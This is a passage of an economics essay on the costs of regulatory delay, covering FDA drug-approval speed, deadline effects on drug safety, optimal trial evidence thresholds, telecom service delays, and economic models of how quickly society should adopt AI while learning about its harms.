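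Cancer drugs show that a multiple of 15 can't be right for every product. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Innovation Politics at the FDA* (2026), the average new cancer drug extends life by two to three months and has a list price at launch of $283,000. Fifteen times that price is about $4.2 million, which would value each year of life gained at $17 million to $25 million. At $300,000 per life-year, the top of the 2005 range, three extra months are worth $75,000, about a quarter of the list price. Insurers often pay less than the list price, and some cancer drugs extend life by much more than the average, but the value of faster approval still depends on which products would arrive sooner.

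The new estimate also seems to treat time differently from the 2005 formula. Multiplying a full year's sales by 15 counts a whole extra year of benefit from everything on the market. In the 2005 formula, launching a drug a year earlier adds a year of benefit at the start and removes one at the end. For the drug that yields $100 million a year for 15 years, the added year is worth $100 million and the lost year is worth $64 million at a 3 per cent discount rate, so the net gain is $36 million. Applying the same proportion to $10.1 trillion gives about $3.6 trillion. The larger figure would be right if medical products stayed useful indefinitely, because there would be no final year to lose.

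The $676 billion is also what Americans spent on products the FDA had already approved, which faster approval can't make available any sooner. The figure is a proxy for spending on future drugs and devices. The substitution problem is larger here, since many new products will replace older ones that already provide much of the same benefit.

Fox Business reports that the estimate includes stronger incentives to innovate as well as earlier access. That would count some of the drug loss that the 2005 study left out. But multiplying sales by 15 gives $10 trillion without counting innovation, so either the full calculation is more complicated or innovation adds little to the one-year figure.

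The range is also in some doubt. Hogberg (2026), in *The Trump Administration’s Best Healthcare Idea Isn’t the One Getting Attention*, gives the same report's estimate as $4 trillion to $61 trillion for consumers and producers combined. The upper figure is about six times $10.1 trillion, so it looks like six full years of benefit with no discounting. Discounting the later years would bring it closer to Philipson's $49 trillion, but Hogberg does not explain the difference.

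Unleash Prosperity also converted these sums into years of life, writing in *Hooray FDA to Speed Up New Drugs* (2026) that faster approval could save Americans "hundreds of millions of years of life". At $100,000 per life-year, $10 trillion equals 100 million life-years and $49 trillion equals 490 million. Even the lower figure means that approving products one year sooner would add more than three months of life for each of about 340 million Americans. At $300,000 per life-year, the same $10 trillion would be about five weeks each.

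### When sales are a poor guide

Sales are a poor measure of a vaccine's value in a pandemic. Governments bought the COVID-19 vaccines and gave them out free, and the benefits went well beyond the people who received them. Mulligan therefore estimated the cost of waiting for them in another way. According to a summary by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute for Economics, he found that even the accelerated approval process cost the United States about a trillion dollars, or about $3,000 per American, by delaying the vaccines just half a year.

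Mulligan used the idea of excess burden, from the economics of taxation. A tax on a product does harm beyond the money it raises, because some people switch to alternatives they like less. A ban on selling a vaccine until approval works like a tax so high that nobody can buy it. The government collects no money, and the whole cost comes from what people do instead. In 2020 people stayed at home and closed businesses, and some turned to remedies outside the FDA's authority, which needed no proof of safety or effectiveness. Withholding an unproven vaccine may therefore push people towards something with even less evidence behind it, and Mulligan argues that a cost-benefit analysis of drug regulation is incomplete if it ignores such remedies.

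The estimated cost of delaying the vaccines by half a year is more than thirty times the gain on all 284 drugs in the 2005 study, although the user-fee acts saved a similar amount of time. Part of the explanation is that much of a pandemic vaccine's value lies in the months when the disease is spreading and the economy is partly closed, and that value is lost if the vaccine arrives later. Under the postponement formula, which doesn't account for this loss, a half-year delay at a 3 per cent discount rate costs 1.5 per cent of a product's worth, so a loss of a trillion dollars would require vaccines worth about $68 trillion.

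The trillion-dollar figure also depends on manufacturers making the doses half a year earlier and officials choosing the right vaccines on less evidence. If factories could have supplied only a few million doses at first, an earlier approval would have saved much less.

Sales can be misleading for a different reason when the delay affects generic drugs. Mulligan cites an estimate that the generics approved in 2017 would reduce Americans' spending on prescriptions by $16 billion a year. Much of a saving like this is a transfer from other drug companies to patients and insurers. In the straight-line example, when the price falls from $100 to $20, the 80 existing patients save a total of $6,400, and the original company loses the same amount in profit. Social surplus rises by only $3,200, all from the 80 new patients who would not pay $100. Lower profits also weaken the incentive to develop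 new drugs. Mulligan concluded that the gains from competition still exceeded the losses from reduced innovation, especially after 2016.

### Delayed telephone services

Economists have also measured the cost of regulatory delay outside medicine. In the United States, telephone regulators controlled prices and could hold up new services. Holding up a service does more harm than pricing it a little above cost, because the higher price drives away only the customers who value the service at little more than it costs, while the delay takes away every customer's surplus. In *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications*, Hausman (1997) set out to estimate that loss, using a method John Hicks had proposed for new goods.

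The method treats a missing product as one priced so high that nobody buys it. Launching the product is then equivalent to cutting that price to the actual one, and consumers gain as they would from any other price cut. To estimate the gain, an economist waits until the product is on sale and measures how many customers it loses when its price rises. The economist uses this to draw a demand curve and extends it up to the price at which nobody would buy. The area under the curve and above the actual price is the consumer surplus for a year. If regulators delayed the product by five years, consumers lost five times that amount, adjusted for discounting and for how large the market would have been in those years.

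This method improves on the 2005 drug study by using data to estimate how demand responds to price, which the study assumed. But the data cover only prices that companies have charged, and much of the surplus lies at higher prices, where the economist has to guess the shape of the demand curve.

The assumed shape of the demand curve can change the estimate of consumer surplus tenfold. Suppose a voice-mail service has sales of $1 billion a year and loses 1.25 per cent of its customers when the price rises by 1 per cent. Call this responsiveness e. If demand is a straight line, consumer surplus is sales divided by 2e, or $400 million a year. If e stays the same at every price, consumer surplus is sales divided by (e − 1), or $4 billion a year. The two curves are nearly identical around the current price, so economists can't use data from that range to choose between them. The difference in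 surplus comes from a small number of customers who, under the second curve, would pay far more than the current price. An economist can report the straight-line result as a cautious estimate, since most plausible curves give a larger surplus.

The $100 treatment in the straight-line example also has an e of 1.25, and patients gain 40 cents per dollar of sales. With the other curve, they gain $4. For them to gain $15, as Philipson's multiple implies, e would have to be just under 1.07, meaning that a 1% price increase would reduce purchases by only slightly more than 1%.

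The value of a communication service to each user depends on how many other people have it, so customers of an established network would pay more than the first customers would have paid years earlier. Equipment may also have been worse or more expensive then. Counting the full surplus of a mature service for every year of delay will therefore overstate the loss. Some of the delay may also have come from the companies, as with late drug applications.

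*Telecommunications Regulation and New Services* addresses that last problem by comparing two systems of regulation in Indiana. At first, the state limited the return that a telephone company could earn on its capital. After the state adopted lighter rules, the company introduced new services at three times the old rate, and expected approval delays almost disappeared. The statistical model first estimates how often the company creates services and then how long each waits for approval, so it accounts for both a drop in the number of services and delays in their release. It predicts that the company would have introduced 12 times as many services if the lighter rules had applied throughout. This count doesn't measure the value of the services, because a minor billing option counts as much as a service that millions of people would use.

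## How are the harms that review prevents counted?

An estimate of the losses from delay needs to be compared with an estimate of the harm that review prevents. If regulators stop a medicine that would have killed a thousand people, no hospital has a record of the deaths they prevented. Economists have tried to count this harm indirectly, mostly by studying what happened when the FDA began to approve drugs faster.

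### Two groups of people nobody can name

Patients who die waiting for a good drug are called the "invisible graveyard". Their doctors record the disease as the cause of death, and no relative can know whether the drug would have saved that patient. But once trials have measured a drug's effect, researchers can estimate how many years of life were lost to the wait. *The importance of greater speed in drug development for advanced malignancies* multiplies the number of eligible patients by the median gain in survival. Nivolumab adds 0.27 years in one type of lung cancer, for which about 45,000 North Americans a year might be eligible. If all of them took it, approval a year earlier would gain about 12,100 life-years.

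The people review protects are harder to count. A drug that regulators reject never goes into wide use, so nobody learns how many patients it would have hurt. Thalidomide is unusual because companies sold it in dozens of other countries, and the injuries there give some idea of what Frances Kelsey prevented by refusing to approve it in the United States.

Approval rules also prevent harm without any rejection. A reviewer may insist on a lower dose or a clearer warning, and a company may abandon a drug that it expects to fail. Philipson and Sun (2007), in *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?*, report that only 8 per cent of the drugs that companies ask to test on humans are eventually approved, compared with 90 per cent of those that get through the last phase of trials and reach a formal application. Most of the screening therefore happens before companies apply for approval.

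Companies would do some of this screening without the FDA, and nobody knows how many of the abandoned drugs would have gone on sale under looser rules. Estimates of drug loss have the same problem. Usually no one finds out whether an abandoned drug would have helped patients, which would make it a loss, or hurt them, which would make it a success for the rules.

### Does blame make regulators too cautious?

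Critics of the FDA argue that its officials have a personal reason to delay. An official who approves a harmful drug may have to face its victims and explain the decision to Congress, but one who delays a good drug doesn't have to face anyone, because the people harmed by the delay are unknown. Officials who want to avoid blame will therefore demand too much evidence and reject too many good drugs.

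Some of the history fits. Congress passed the 1938 drug law after an outcry over the deaths from Elixir Sulfanilamide, whose victims were easy to identify. Olson, in *How have user fees affected FDA*, attributed the slow reviews before 1992 partly to the agency's caution.

The argument depends on the victims of delay staying silent, but people with AIDS protested for faster approval. The BMJ describes a protester whose shirt bore the instruction, if he died, to "just drop my body on the steps of the FDA". In 1992, Congress passed the first user-fee act.

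Drug companies also speak up about delays, since they know what each month of waiting costs them. An article in The New York Review of Books argued that the fees they pay give the FDA an interest in approving drugs, because approval "produces no argument from the company". By 2008 the fees covered about half of the $680 million the agency spent on reviewing new drugs.

Deadlines add to this pressure. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) point out in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* that anyone can see when the FDA misses a deadline, and that the agency then risks losing fees and staff. The damage from a bad approval is uncertain and may take years to appear, so after 1992 lateness was in some ways a more visible mistake than a bad approval.

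None of this proves that the FDA became too lax. Officials are blamed both for approving harmful drugs and for delaying useful ones, and the strength of that blame probably varies with how well patients are organised. Researchers can't tell from incentives alone whether the agency is too cautious, so they have looked at what happened to patients.

### How researchers reached 56,000 life-years

Philipson and colleagues compared the gains from faster approval under the user-fee acts with the harm from drugs that companies later withdrew. They first checked whether safety withdrawals had become more common. About 2 to 3 per cent of drugs left the market for safety reasons both before and after the acts, and adjusting for the shorter time newer drugs had been on sale made no significant difference. But withdrawals are so rare that the test could easily have missed a change. Among 300 drugs, 2.5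 per cent is seven or eight withdrawals, and a 50 per cent rise would add only about four.

The researchers then made a deliberately pessimistic estimate. They listed the drugs that companies had submitted under the acts and later withdrawn, including the painkillers Vioxx and Bextra, and collected the deaths reported to the FDA's adverse-event database. For each death, they looked up how much longer a person of that age and sex could expect to live. Where a report gave no age, they used the average for that drug. The total came to about 55,600 life-years, which they rounded to 56,000.

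They called this an "extreme upper bound" because of four assumptions:

- without the acts, the FDA would never have approved any of these drugs;
- the drugs helped nobody;
- the drugs caused every reported death;
- everyone who died would otherwise have had an average life expectancy.

Each assumption raises the estimate. Many people who take a new medicine are old or seriously ill, and some of them would have died soon anyway.

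The figure leaves out unreported deaths and any harm from drugs that stayed on sale, so it is still not an upper bound on all the harm. It also leaves out about 16,000 reported hospitalisations, which the researchers conceded could outweigh the gains if valued highly enough. At $100,000 per life-year, they valued the deaths at $4.4 billion in 1992 dollars, while their lowest estimate of the social gain was $18 billion. Each hospitalisation would have to cost about $850,000 to close that gap, which seems implausible.

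Unreported deaths are a more serious problem. If the database contained only one in ten of the deaths, the loss would be $44 billion, more than the highest estimate of the gain, $31 billion. Nobody knows the true proportion, but Carpenter and colleagues describe "massive underreporting" of adverse events.

Carpenter and colleagues' own 2012 estimate, from the same FDA reporting system, shows how uncertain these counts are. They associated each safety withdrawal with 29,741 additional reports involving a death. At that rate, two withdrawals would involve more deaths than the total life-years that Philipson and colleagues calculated for all the withdrawn drugs. Carpenter and colleagues treat their figure as only suggestive, because the reports record what doctors and manufacturers suspected and can't establish that a drug caused a death.

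### Approvals just before the deadline

*Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs approved in the last two months before a user-fee deadline with drugs approved at other times, to look for signs of haste.

Of 313 drugs approved between 1993 and 2004, 97 fell in the two-month window, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Companies later withdrew 14 of those 97 (14 per cent) for safety reasons or had to add a "black box", the FDA's most prominent warning, to the label, compared with 7 of the other 216 (3 per cent). Vioxx and Rezulin, a diabetes drug withdrawn for damaging the liver, were both approved close to a deadline, according to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*.

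The FDA replied that its records gave different approval times and that it could not reproduce the results. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, an agency official said that the vast majority of new drugs won approval at or just before the deadline, whereas the researchers had counted fewer than a third. The dates matter because a small correction can move a drug into or out of that group.

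Carpenter published corrected figures that July. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, he admitted missing four or five black-box warnings but said that the FDA had missed "a whole bunch" too. In the new data, which ran to 2005, 15 per cent of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline had serious safety problems, compared with 5 per cent of the 226 others. The rate for drugs approved near a deadline was therefore about three times the rate for the others, down from more than four times in the original figures.

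These percentages represent roughly 13 drugs near the deadline and 11 at other times. If three of the 13 belonged in the other group, the rates would be 12 and 6 per cent, so the result is sensitive to a few disputed dates.

The 2012 study by Carpenter and colleagues gave clearer evidence that deadlines affected the timing of FDA decisions. For priority drugs with a six-month deadline, a drug still under review was eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. There was no such peak before the deadlines were introduced.

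They also examined the safety of 337 drugs, adjusting for the disease treated, the drug's novelty, its priority status, the year and the company's experience. For drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a new black-box warning were 3.3 times as high as for other drugs, and those of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high. The published standard errors imply wide 95 per cent ranges, roughly 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals.

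Rushed work at the end of a review could explain the link. FDA staff told government inspectors in 2003 that deadlines left too little time to consult outside advisers and settle the wording of labels. But reviewers may also take longest over the drugs that worry them most. Those drugs would then tend to be approved near the deadline, and would cause more trouble later even if the FDA had taken another two months. The adjustments can't rule this out, because the data don't measure how worried the reviewers were.

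In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reanalysed the 2012 results with corrected data and more explanatory variables. They found the link "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, which had an interest in the answer, but Carpenter had already conceded some errors in the earlier data.

The results are evidence against hurrying to finish a review by a fixed date. Even if the link is real, it doesn't show that slower review is safer in general. A drug approved in the fourth month was reviewed faster than one approved in the tenth, yet it belongs to the comparison group, which had fewer problems. Carpenter suggested that Congress rely less on deadlines and more on hiring staff.

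Olson used a more direct measure of speed, the length of each review, and related it to later reports of serious reactions. *Pharmaceutical Policy Change and the Safety of New Drugs* (Olson 2002) found that the faster reviews of the early 1990s were associated with more such reports. *The risk we bear* (Olson 2008) found the same for drugs approved from 1990 to 2001, after adjusting for how widely each drug was used, the patients' age, sex and illnesses, and whether the drug was already sold abroad. However, the economists Henry Grabowski and Richard Wang found no significant link between review time and serious reactions.

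Results like these depend heavily on what researchers adjust for. The FDA gives its fastest reviews to drugs for serious diseases, and patients with those diseases die or are hospitalized more often whatever drug they take. If researchers don't fully account for this, faster review will look more dangerous than it is. They can also adjust for too much. Olson's 2008 study adjusted for black-box warnings, but if faster reviews lead to more warnings, that adjustment could hide some of the harm. Olson also acknowledged that a link between speed and harm would still have to be weighed against the drugs' benefits.

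### Cancer drugs approved on early evidence

Accelerated approval offers a better test, because later trials can show which of the drugs approved early worked. Since 1992 the FDA has been able to approve a drug for a serious disease before anyone has shown that it helps patients live longer or feel better. The company relies on a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour shrinkage, that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. It must then run a confirmatory trial, after which the FDA can convert the approval to a regular one or seek the drug's withdrawal. In recent years most of these approvals have been for cancer drugs.

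The best-known estimate is that accelerated approval gave 911,000 American cancer patients a total of about 263,000 extra life-years between 2006 and 2022. The researchers counted the survival gains of patients treated between a drug's accelerated and full approval, according to Johnson & Johnson's *Cancer patients need more time*. *The accelerated approval program for oncology drugs*, a defence of the estimate, gives a range of 148,000 to 368,000 life-years under different assumptions.

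Counting drugs instead of life-years gives a less favourable picture. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed 46 approvals for more than five years. In 19 of them, confirmatory trials found no improvement in survival or quality of life, and another seven had no results yet. Defenders of the larger estimate reply that counting drugs gives a rarely used drug the same weight as one that has helped tens of thousands of people. The larger estimate and the drug count can both be correct if a few very good drugs account for most of the gain.

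In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) studied 90 uses of cancer drugs in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, and estimated a gain of 76,164 life-years. Three approvals, one for melanoma and two for lung cancer, accounted for 68 per cent of that gain. About 45 per cent of patients took drugs for uses that trials eventually showed to extend life, and 48 per cent took them for uses with no survival benefit. In four uses, patients appear to have lost life-years.

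Naci and colleagues criticise the 263,000 estimate, which the drug industry sponsored, for leaving out 47 per cent of the eligible approvals and relying partly on studies without random assignment. The two totals also cover very different numbers of patients, so comparing them per patient is fairer. *Clinical Benefits of the Accelerated Approval Program in Oncology* provides another estimate for breast cancer.

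| Estimate | Patients | Life-years gained | Average gain per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer drugs, industry-sponsored study | 911,000 | 263,000 | 3.5 months |
| Cancer drugs, Naci and colleagues (Medicare) | 178,708 | 76,164 | 5.1 months |
| Breast cancer, *Clinical Benefits* | 233,305 | nearly 160,000 | 8 months |
| Breast cancer, Naci and colleagues (Medicare) | 31,245 | 1,648 | 19 days |

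For cancer drugs as a whole, the critics' average is higher, so the totals differ because of the number of patients. For breast cancer, the averages differ thirteenfold. Medicare patients are older and the studies may cover different drugs, but a gap that large suggests that the assumptions about survival matter a lot.

Naci and colleagues attribute part of their low figure to how long confirmation took. In breast cancer, drug uses that extended life left the accelerated stage after an average of 16 months, while the others stayed in it for 36, so patients had more time to take the drugs that didn't help them. Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’* (2025) reports that the most beneficial cancer drugs also tended to gain regular approval sooner.

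All these estimates assume that without accelerated approval, patients would have waited until the date when the drug actually won regular approval. But a company with nothing to sell has more reason to hurry its trial, and patients who can't get the drug elsewhere have more reason to join. In 2022 government inspectors found that 35 of 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials were behind schedule, according to *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026). If the wait would have been shorter, the estimates overstate the benefit of early approval. They understate it if some drugs would never have existed without accelerated approval, which is plausible for small companies that need early sales to survive.

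Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per life-year gained. (The match with the figure of 263,000 life-years is a coincidence.) The cost ranged from $26,000 per life-year for melanoma to $4.5 million for breast cancer. Some of this money is profit for drug companies, so it isn't all a loss to society. On the other hand, Naci and colleagues did not count the side effects of drugs that failed to extend life, which can be severe in cancer treatment.

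### What withdrawals leave out

Withdrawals reveal only the worst safety problems. Few drugs are withdrawn for safety reasons, yet about a third of the 222 drugs approved between 2001 and 2010 turned out to have serious safety concerns, according to an analysis described in The People's Pharmacy's *Do Quick Approvals Mean More Safety Concerns?*. Most drugs with such problems stay on sale with new warnings, so a count based on withdrawals misses any injuries they cause.

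Some injuries are also hard to recognise as the effect of a drug. A doctor may well suspect a new drug if a healthy young patient's liver fails. Doctors are less likely to report a heart attack in an elderly patient with arthritis, because it could easily have happened without the drug. Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, which are common even among people who don't take it.

A drug with no side effects can still shorten lives if it replaces one that works. Suppose 10,000 patients switch from a treatment that adds four months of life to a new one that adds nothing. They lose about 3,300 life-years, but nobody files an adverse-event report, and any estimate based on sales counts the new drug's sales as a benefit. The 1962 requirement to prove that drugs work guards against this kind of harm, which safety data can't measure.

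Approval rules also produce evidence about whether drugs work. A company that already sells a drug has little to gain from a trial that might show it doesn't work. Making approval depend on trials gives companies a reason to run them, and the results help patients for as long as doctors use the drug. Edward Cliff, one of the researchers on the 2024 study, said in a statement from the AACR, an American cancer research association, that the FDA loses much of its leverage over further trials once it grants regular approval. The harm from waiting falls on patients who are ill now, while many of those who benefit from the evidence will become ill later.

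The rules also give people reason to trust approved drugs, although no study described here estimates the value of that trust. If doctors and insurers can't tell good drugs from bad ones, they may hesitate to use either. In 2021 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug that initially cost $56,000 a year, and three of the agency's outside advisers resigned over the weak evidence. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that insurers restrict access to drugs with accelerated approval because they often doubt the benefits. Some patients therefore wait for a drug even after the FDA has approved it, so an estimate that counts every month of earlier approval as a month of earlier treatment will overstate what they gain.

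## When is it worth waiting for more evidence?

Estimates of drug lag, and of the harm that review prevents, are based on rules already in force. Someone writing a new rule has to decide in advance how much evidence to demand, and more evidence usually takes longer to collect. Statisticians and economists have worked out how large a drug trial should be to minimize harm to patients. Since 2023, economists have also modeled how fast society should adopt AI while still learning about its dangers.

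### How much proof should a drug need?

Drug companies normally have to show a trial result so strong that a useless drug would produce it by luck no more than 2.5 per cent of the time. By convention, this permitted rate of false approval is the same for mild and deadly diseases. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) asked which false-approval rate and trial size would minimise expected harm to patients.

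An earlier version of the paper, by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), sets out the calculation:

Expected harm = ½ c₁(αN + n) + ½ c₂N(β + γn)

The first term covers a drug that doesn't work and has side effects. N people have the disease, and the regulator wrongly approves the drug with probability α, so on average αN of them take it without benefit. The trial also gives it to n patients, while another n receive a placebo or the existing treatment. Each person who takes the drug suffers harm c₁.

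The second term covers a drug that works. The regulator wrongly rejects it with probability β, and a rejection leaves each of the N patients with harm c₂. γn is the harm from delay. The researchers set γ at 0.00004, so each extra patient in each arm of the trial adds 0.004 per cent of the harm of never having the drug. The factors of ½ in the formula reflect an assumption that the drug is as likely to work as not.

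A stricter threshold lowers α but raises β. A larger trial can lower both, but patients wait longer.

The researchers scored each disease from 0 to 1 by adding a year's deaths to the years people lived with disability, then dividing by the number of people affected. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. The same method gave 0.07 for the side effects of medical treatment, which they used as c₁ for every disease. By these scores, taking a useless drug is worse than going without a working one for the average prostate cancer patient, but far less bad for the average pancreatic cancer patient.

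The best trial for pancreatic cancer has 1,027 patients in each half, and the best for prostate cancer has 2,414. The table shows the formula's results for these numbers, first with the usual threshold and then with the best one. Each result is the expected harm per 1,000 people with the disease, counting a death as 1.

| Source of harm | Pancreatic, 2.5% threshold | Pancreatic, 27.9% threshold | Prostate, 2.5% threshold | Prostate, 1.2% threshold |
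|---|---|---|---|---|
| False approval | 1 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| False rejection | 68 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Trial and delay | 16 | 16 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Total | 85 | 30 | 3.5 | 3.3 |

For pancreatic cancer, the usual threshold nearly triples the expected harm, because a working drug would fail a trial of this size 19 per cent of the time. For prostate cancer, the threshold is slightly too lenient, and correcting it makes little difference.

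In the final version, Isakov and colleagues put the best threshold at 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer. In the 2015 version, the best threshold was above 2.5 per cent for 20 of the 25 leading causes of death covered, including cirrhosis of the liver at 16.6 per cent. The exceptions, such as diabetes and breast cancer, are common diseases that already have treatments.

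These thresholds depend heavily on the assumptions. Montazerhodjat and Lo point out that the best threshold would rise from 27.9 to 51.2 per cent if pancreatic drugs had a 60 per cent chance of working instead of 50. If the chance were 40 per cent, the same formula would give a threshold of roughly 17 per cent.

They also count the whole burden of the disease as the harm from rejecting a working drug, as if the drug would cure everyone, though the average new cancer drug adds only a few months of life. If a pancreatic cancer drug removed a tenth of the disease's burden, the best threshold would be about 3.5 per cent, close to the one in use. The case for a much looser standard is therefore strongest for drugs that might do a great deal of good.

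According to the UCLA Anderson Review, the FDA can relax its standard and accept a higher risk that a drug is ineffective when patients have few other treatments.

### What waiting is worth when a mistake is permanent

The trial formula treats approval as final. In practice, a regulator can withdraw a drug and a company can switch off an AI system, but some of the damage may be irreversible. Postponing the decision then has option value, which Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed in 1974 for choices such as whether to build on wild land.

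Suppose a hospital group can install an AI system this year or next, and each year of use is worth $10 million. Its managers know that staff who rely on the system will lose some of their own skills. There is an 80 per cent chance that staff can relearn them at little cost. Otherwise the loss is permanent, and the group ends the second year $60 million worse off, whichever year it installed the system. If the group waits, a year of research will show which is true. (The example ignores discounting.)

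If the group installs the system now, it gains $10 million in the first year. In the second year, it has an 80 per cent chance of gaining another $10 million and a 20 per cent chance of losing $60 million, so the expected total gain is $6 million. If the group waits, it gains nothing in the first year and installs the system only if the skills can be relearned, for an expected gain of $8 million. An analyst who compared installing now with never installing would recommend installing now, even though waiting has the higher expected gain.

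Waiting gives up $10 million for certain but avoids a 20 per cent chance of a permanent $60 million loss. Avoiding that risk is worth $12 million, so the group should wait. If the permanent loss were only $40 million, avoiding the risk would be worth $8 million, and the group should install the system at once.

The research also has to be reliable. If it would detect a permanent loss only half the time, waiting would be worth $2 million, less than the $6 million from installing now. Waiting is the better choice only if the research would detect a permanent loss at least five times in six. If the group could learn nothing without using the system, waiting would be worth nothing, because installing it in the second year without new evidence has an expected loss of $4 million.

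### Gradual adoption when evidence comes with time

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) presented the first economic model to apply this reasoning to the whole economy's use of AI. In the model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If a disaster occurs, sectors try to switch back, but some can't, and there the new technology keeps causing damage that exceeds the value of what it produces.

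Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming. The worked example starts with a 20 per cent chance that one is. This is double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI researchers, which was about 10 per cent, to include lesser harms. If a disaster is coming, the chance that it strikes is 5 per cent a year. Each year without one therefore lowers the chance that one is still coming, to 8 per cent after 20 years and 3 per cent after 40.

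A sector should switch when this year's gain is greater than the expected loss from a disaster. That loss is the chance of a disaster this year, times the chance that the sector can't switch back, times what it would then lose. At the start, the combined chance of a disaster and being unable to switch back is 20 per cent × 5 per cent × 50 per cent, or one in 200 a year. The least dangerous sectors switch first, and the others follow as people become more confident.

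In the example, the old technology grows by 2 per cent a year and the discount rate is 4 per cent. The table shows the share of sectors that would use the new technology under their formula.

| Years without a disaster | Chance a disaster is still coming | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |

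Full adoption takes about 40 years for the slower-growing technology and almost 60 for the faster one. The faster one takes longer partly because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage is proportional to how productive the technology is, so the potential damage grows faster too. Delay also matters less when most of the benefit lies far in the future. With a 4 per cent discount rate, the first year's output is only about 0.2 per cent of the technology's discounted total at 3.8 per cent growth, compared with 1.4 per cent at 2.6 per cent growth.

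The second reason makes the result sensitive to the discount rate. At 6 per cent, the same formula gives full adoption after about 24 years for the faster-growing technology and about 31 for the slower one, which reverses the order. In the published version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), the damage must also be large for faster growth to justify slower adoption. The case for gradual adoption is more robust because it requires only that the harm be permanent and that information about it keep arriving.

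Without regulation, companies in this model adopt the new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that the government can improve the outcome by barring it from the most dangerous sectors until a set date. That rule delays far less than a general pause, but officials have to know which sectors are the most dangerous.

In the model, people also learn at the same rate however little they use the technology. Even if no sector has switched to it, people can find out about a disaster or be reassured when none appears. Acemoglu and Lensman made this assumption mostly for simplicity, and argue that people can often recognise misuses before a technology is in full use. They acknowledge that early adoption might speed up learning.

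### When only use reveals the harm

Changing that assumption can reverse the advice, as Gans (2024) shows in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. His model has two periods, and the chance of detecting a harm in the first equals the share of the economy using AI. If half the economy adopts it, a real harm has a 50 per cent chance of being detected. If adoption is paused entirely, nobody learns anything about the harm.

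Suppose AI provides benefits worth 10 in each period, but also does damage of 30 in each period if it turns out to be harmful. Benefits in the second period count 90 per cent as much as those in the first. Someone who expected to learn nothing would adopt AI only if the chance of harm were below one in three.

Now suppose the chance of harm is 40 per cent, but society can stop using AI if it proves harmful. Adopting it everywhere has an expected loss of 2 in the first period. By the second, everyone knows whether it is harmful, and there is a 60 per cent chance of going on to gain 10, which is worth 5.4 after discounting. The total is 3.4, so adoption is worthwhile even though it loses money at first. In general, full adoption is best when the chance of harm is below (1 + δ)b/(d + δb), where b is the benefit, d the damage and δ the weight on the second period. Here that is 49 per cent. (The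 draft's proposition has a minus sign in the denominator, but its own payoffs imply a plus.)

If a laboratory test could reveal the harm just as reliably, waiting for the result would be better, because society would avoid the first period's expected loss of 2 and still get the 5.4.

When adoption is permanent, people who learn that AI is harmful can't undo the adoption that has already happened. The table shows how much of the economy should adopt AI in the first period, using the same benefit and damage. The last column assumes a test that always finds the harm by the second period.

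| Chance of harm | No learning | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, permanent | Learning by testing, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | All | All | All | All |
| 30% | All | All | 59% | None |
| 35% | None | All | 46% | None |
| 40% | None | All | None | None |
| 50% | None | None | None | None |

At a 35 per cent chance of harm, the best first step ranges from full adoption to none, even though the benefit and the damage are the same in every column. Economists who agreed on every estimate of cost and risk could therefore still recommend opposite policies. Permanence alone doesn't determine the best policy either, because a cautious planner who can learn only by using AI should adopt it in part of the economy to find out more.

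*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of the paper, says there is no reason to delay if only real-world use can expose harms. That is too strong for irreversible harms, as the fourth column shows. Gans's own newspaper essay, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), is more cautious and calls for small-scale experiments while the damage can still be limited.

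His argument also concerns the use of AI, while the 2023 open letter that prompted it asked developers to stop training larger models. During such a pause, people would have kept using existing models and learning from them, but they would have learned less about the dangers that appear only in larger ones.

### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models how people learn more about a technology as it grows in scale and as time passes. In the model, some harms come to light only after enough of both. For example, if a drug's side effect strikes one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 1,027 people has only about a 10 per cent chance of including a single case. And if the side effect takes ten years to appear, a two-year trial will miss it however many patients take part.

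The regulator in this model has a further problem because the developer knows more about the technology and has less to lose than society does. Suppose society would gain 10 from continuing if the technology is safe and lose 30 if it is not, while the developer would gain 10 or lose 10. Society should continue only if the chance of harm is below 25 per cent, but the developer will want to continue whenever it is below 50 per cent. If the developer chooses to stop, stopping is also best for society. If it wants to continue, the regulator can't tell whether the developer thinks the chance of harm is 5 per cent or 45 per cent.

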